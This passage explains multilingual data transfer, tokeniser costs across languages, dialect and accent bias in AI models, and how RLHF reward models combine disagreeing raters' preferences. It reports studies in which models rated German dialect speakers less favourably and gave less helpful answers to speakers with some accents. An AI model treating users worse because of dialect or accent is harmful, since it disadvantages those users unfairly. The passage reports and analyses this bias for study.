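English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Pairs that shared a writing system averaged −0.23, and other pairs averaged −0.39. Both averages are negative, so the typical partner interfered more than it helped, but the interference was smaller when the languages shared a script. Longpre and colleagues think this is mainly because languages with the same script can share word fragments. Help was often one-sided. French and Spanish had similar effects on each other, but Chinese and Farsi did not.

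Transfer means that counting a language's own text can understate what a model has learned about it. Longpre and colleagues therefore estimate a language's effective data as

effective data = own text + Σ τᵢ × (text in related or common language i) + τ_other × (all other text)

where each τ measures how useful the other text is. Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens of its own and a related language has 20 billion. If τ is 0.1, the related text is worth another 2 billion tokens. With separate weights for the most relevant languages, the formula explained 82% of the variation in loss on mixes that the team had held back, compared with 66% without them. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) likewise found that the total transfer from other languages helps predict each language's loss.

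Repeating scarce text helps less and less. In the full version of the formula, a language with U distinct tokens can get at most U(1 + 1/λ) tokens of effective data from its own text, where λ measures how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.5, a billion distinct tokens could never count as more than three billion, however many times the model trained on them.

Training text from a related language matters most when a language has very little text of its own. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, with either English or Russian as the dominant language. When the dominant language supplied up to half of the text, English and Russian worked about equally well. At 60% or more, Russian was slightly better for the remaining languages. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss, so a developer does not have to choose between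 a closely related language and one with rich and varied text.

Adding languages can also strain a model's capacity, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. For a model with N parameters, K languages and D tokens per language, Longpre and colleagues fitted

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11/N^α + B × K^(−0.04)/D^β

The first exponent is positive because more languages have to share the same parameters. The second is negative because training on one language also improves the model's performance on others, so each needs somewhat less text. Under the fitted formula, serving four times as many languages without raising the loss takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is about 32% less text per language.

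Foroutan and colleagues found no significant curse of multilinguality when they went from 25 to 400 languages. English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages when each language had its natural share of the web. It rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, when they gave rarer languages more weight. The two studies may disagree partly because Longpre and colleagues divided the text equally between languages, while Foroutan and colleagues kept English at 40% of the text and, under the natural distribution, most of the languages they added had very little text.

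### The cost of a tokeniser built for other languages

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common strings of letters usually get their own tokens, while rare ones are split into several. A tokeniser with a vocabulary built mainly from English will therefore split a sentence in Khmer or Tigrinya into many more tokens than an English sentence of the same length.

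People who use languages that need more tokens pay more for the same amount of text, because companies charge by the token. Companies also limit how many tokens a model can consider at once, so these users can give it less text. If the limit is 100,000 tokens and an English token covers four characters on average, the model can read 400,000 characters of English but only 40,000 in a language that needs ten times as many tokens per character.

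Burkert and colleagues measured these ratios in the models they tested. Close European languages needed about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English. With Google's tokeniser, the highest ratio for any language was 3.4, but with Mistral's and NVIDIA's, some languages needed 10 to 13 times as many tokens as English. The same Khmer text could require about six times as many tokens with one company's tokeniser as with another's. Scarce text therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because developers facing the same scarcity built tokenisers with very different results.

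Token counts per character are harder to compare across writing systems. Chinese, Japanese and Korean needed 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English, but a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter, so the gap for a whole Chinese document is much smaller. A high token count also does not show that a model understands a language badly.

### Dialects and accents

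Figures for a whole language can hide gaps between its speakers. A model may be trained on plenty of German text but little in Bavarian or Low German, and web statistics that count only German would not show the difference.

A model can also disadvantage dialect speakers even when it interprets their words correctly. *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2025) reports that models including GPT-5 and Llama rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports that models can also associate English dialects with stereotypes.

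These findings fit historical bias at least as well as representation bias. If people have often described dialect speakers as uneducated, a model can learn the stereotype from a representative sample of those descriptions. Adding more text in the dialect might help the model interpret it more accurately without changing the stereotype, much as adding résumés failed to correct the hiring model trained on biased ratings.

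Speech also reveals a speaker's accent. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested models that answer spoken questions. When judges scored the helpfulness of each answer separately from 1 to 5, accent had no significant effect over 2,880 scores. When judges compared pairs of answers, those given to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to every other accent. The difference was in helpfulness rather than politeness, since judges called 88% of the respectfulness comparisons ties.

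The two methods may disagree because most of the separate scores were 3, which made small differences hard to detect. Combining the results also partly cancelled out differences between models. The gap between the best and worst accents was 0.59 points for LFM2-Audio but only 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni.

*VIBE* (2026) checked its results on accents with a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers. Models that showed more accent bias on the first set tended to show more on the second (rank correlation 0.76). Bias was greatest when the models gave advice and smallest when they reviewed candidates. By contrast, *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine models fairly robust to speakers' demographics but highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options. The findings do not necessarily conflict, because questions with fixed options leave a model less room to vary its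 answer than a request for advice does.

As with NIST's tests of face recognition, researchers can use these tests of finished models to show that a gap exists, but not that the training data caused it. They could still narrow down the causes without retraining the models on different mixes of accents. If the gap disappears when the model receives a correct written transcript, the problem is in how the model processes the sound. If the model transcribes every accent correctly but still gives some speakers worse answers, it is responding to the accent itself, and more recordings may not help.

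### How a reward model averages its raters

After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, to make a model's answers more useful. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The language model produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.
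4. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If raters choose A with probability p, the gap that fits their choices is therefore

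gap = ln[p/(1 − p)]

Suppose 60% of raters belong to group 1, who choose A 90% of the time, and 40% belong to group 2, who choose B 90% of the time. A model fitted to group 1 alone would put the gap between the scores for A and B at ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and one fitted to group 2 alone would put it at −2.20. Together, the raters choose A in 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of comparisons, which gives a gap of 0.32. A gap that small implies that raters have only a weak preference between the two answers, although nearly all of them have a clear one.

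The table shows how the result changes with the groups' shares of the ratings.

| Ratings from group 1 | Ratings from group 2 | Rate for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 60% | 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

If group 2 makes up 40% of users but supplies only 10% of the ratings, under-representation raises the gap from 0.32 to 1.52. Recruiting more raters from group 2 would correct that increase, but the score would still be wrong for both groups. At equal shares, the score shows no preference.

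More ratings in the same proportions would not help either, because the pooled score loses information about group 2 that the data already contain. With 1,000 ratings of this pair, 100 of them from group 2, a developer who knew the raters' groups could estimate group 2's own gap with a standard error of about 0.33, which is precise enough to show a strong preference for B.

Training on the score can then exaggerate a small majority. If the language model initially gives A and B equally often, the best policy under the penalty gives A with odds of e^(gap/β) to 1, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.32, the model gives A 58% of the time, as often as the pooled raters choose it. With β = 0.1, it gives A 96% of the time, so group 2 rarely gets the answer it prefers.

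Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this problem. Even with unlimited data, the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those that suit group u is at least

ε(1 − share of group u) / 4D

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and D is an upper bound on the size of the features that describe an answer. The minimum distance grows as the group's share shrinks. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar lower bound on how much reward the group loses when developers train a language model on the pooled score.

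### Hidden context and the Borda count

Raters can disagree because of information missing from the reward model's data, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It includes who the rater is, what instructions the rater received and random lapses of judgement.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of the students who rate it come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The richer students gain a little, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

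The choices show which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Suppose that 80% of students lose one unit of benefit when the answer includes the grant, and the other 20% gain ten. Including the grant then raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. A reward model trained on choices would still score the answer without the grant higher, because 80% of raters prefer it. If raters could report their benefit accurately as a number, ordinary least squares would recover the average.

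Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. Here it means the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. Under this ranking, an answer that would win every head-to-head vote can still place below another.

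For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the highest Borda count. B may be a reasonable compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But the result depends on which options are included, and A would win without C.

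Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the 60% group ranked B, their second choice, last, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%. A's would stay at 60%, now the highest, so the group would get its favourite answer.

The comparison with voting is imperfect because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous number of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point, citing work by Dai and Fleisig. It also argues that every way of training on preferences contains some rule for making a collective decision, even if the developer did not choose one.

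As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range can be a sign to developers that hidden context matters. The team tested the method on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. It detected the conflict without any information about the two sets of instructions. Penalising answers with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to disguised harmful requests.

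The method does not determine whose preference should prevail. When answer A gets 58% of the votes in a single comparison with answer B, two groups may disagree sharply or everyone may be nearly indifferent, and only other comparisons or information about the raters can show which.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose to keep the groups' preferences apart. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, does not need to know who belongs to which group. It provisionally sorts the raters into groups, fits a reward model to each, reassigns the raters according to which reward model best explains their choices, and repeats. It then trains one language model to make the lowest group's result as high as possible:

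maximise over π: min over groups u of [average score from group u's reward model − β × distance from the original model]

where π is the language model's policy for choosing answers.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran one experiment on film reviews with the small language model GPT-2. The majority preferred positive reviews and did not care about length, while the minority preferred short reviews and did not care about sentiment. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not meet the minority's preference for short ones. They report that MaxMin training satisfied such mixed preferences better, both in this experiment and with a larger model, Tulu2-7B.

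The film experiment is a favourable case because a review can be both short and positive. In the example with answers A and B, no answer satisfies both groups. If the two groups' scores are on the same scale and the model starts out giving the answers equally often, MaxMin gives each answer half the time. It would do this whether group 2 made up 40% of raters or 1%, so a very small group would have as much influence as everyone else combined.

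Developers also need an independent reason to treat the groups' scores as comparable, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the gaps between a group's scores. Adding one point to all of group 1's scores would not change any predicted choice, but it would make group 1 look better off. In the example, with a weak penalty, MaxMin would then give A only about 27% of the time.

MaxMin is also expensive. *MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models takes more computation, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

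### Predicting a range of opinions

Some newer methods try to represent the spread of opinion instead of finding one answer for everybody. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use language models to predict how the people of a country would divide on a survey question. The method needs no survey answers for training:

1. A language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question. Age and gender always count.
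2. The software combines these attributes into groups and uses public statistics to estimate each group's share of the population.
3. For each group, a language model writes a typical profile and then several different perspectives on the question.
4. A language model predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. The software averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

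The team tested the method on 28,763 pairs of country and question across 131 countries. They measured error by Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the predicted and real distributions of answers match. The table compares the method with Modular Pluralism, a 2024 approach that uses models trained on writing from different communities.

| Model that predicts the answers | Modular Pluralism | New method, groups weighted by population | New method, groups weighted equally |
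|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

Equal weights worked best, which is surprising because a country's overall opinion depends on how many people are in each group. Wu and colleagues found that their predictions tended to be less accurate for groups with larger weights, so weighting by population gave more influence to the worse predictions. The estimated population shares are also rough because the method multiplies separate statistics. If 20% of people are over 65 and 30% have a degree, it assumes that 6% fit both descriptions, even if few older people went to university. Equal weighting is therefore a practical correction for this system, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating it as a general rule of fairness.

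Training Mistral-7B on actual opinion distributions from surveys gave a lower error on new questions (0.217) than the new method did (0.292). The new method did better with the other three models. Wu and colleagues say that its output should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

### Objections to using groups

A person's demographic group may be a weak predictor of their views. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer answer A. Knowing a person's sex raises the chance of guessing their preference correctly from 50% to only 55%. If a developer trained a separate reward model for women, it would score A just 0.20 higher than the alternative, but a language model trained on it with β = 0.1 would give women A 88% of the time. This would turn a slight statistical difference into a stereotype, and the 45% of women who prefer the other answer would usually get A.

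Wu and colleagues showed that a single view per group leaves out variation within the group. On the questions where they could check groups against individual survey records, using one perspective per group gave a group-level error of 0.381, while using several gave 0.267. Demographic details still improved most of their predictions, so the labels carried some information. But using those labels to predict the spread of answers in a group is easier to justify than using them to assume what one member wants.

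Better context can often replace the label. The college chatbot could ask students directly whether they need financial help, which is more relevant than their ethnicity or neighbourhood. Users can also state their preferences on matters of taste, such as the length of an answer. These options do not work for every decision, because developers must still choose how a model behaves before it has any information about the user.

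Other disagreements should not be settled separately for each group. Wu and colleagues mention vaccination, where attitudes vary with trust in institutions, religious belief and experience even when the medical evidence is clear. A language model giving health advice can use that information to address people's particular worries, but its answer on whether a vaccine is safe should not change to match what each group prefers to hear.

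The same applies to requests for help with harming someone. If one group of raters wanted a model to comply, a rule that protects the worst-off group's score could give those raters a near-veto over the model's safeguards. Developers therefore have to decide which questions are matters of preference before they choose a way to combine the ratings. People will disagree about which questions those are, for example on abortion or religious dress, where facts, values and the rights of others are hard to separate.
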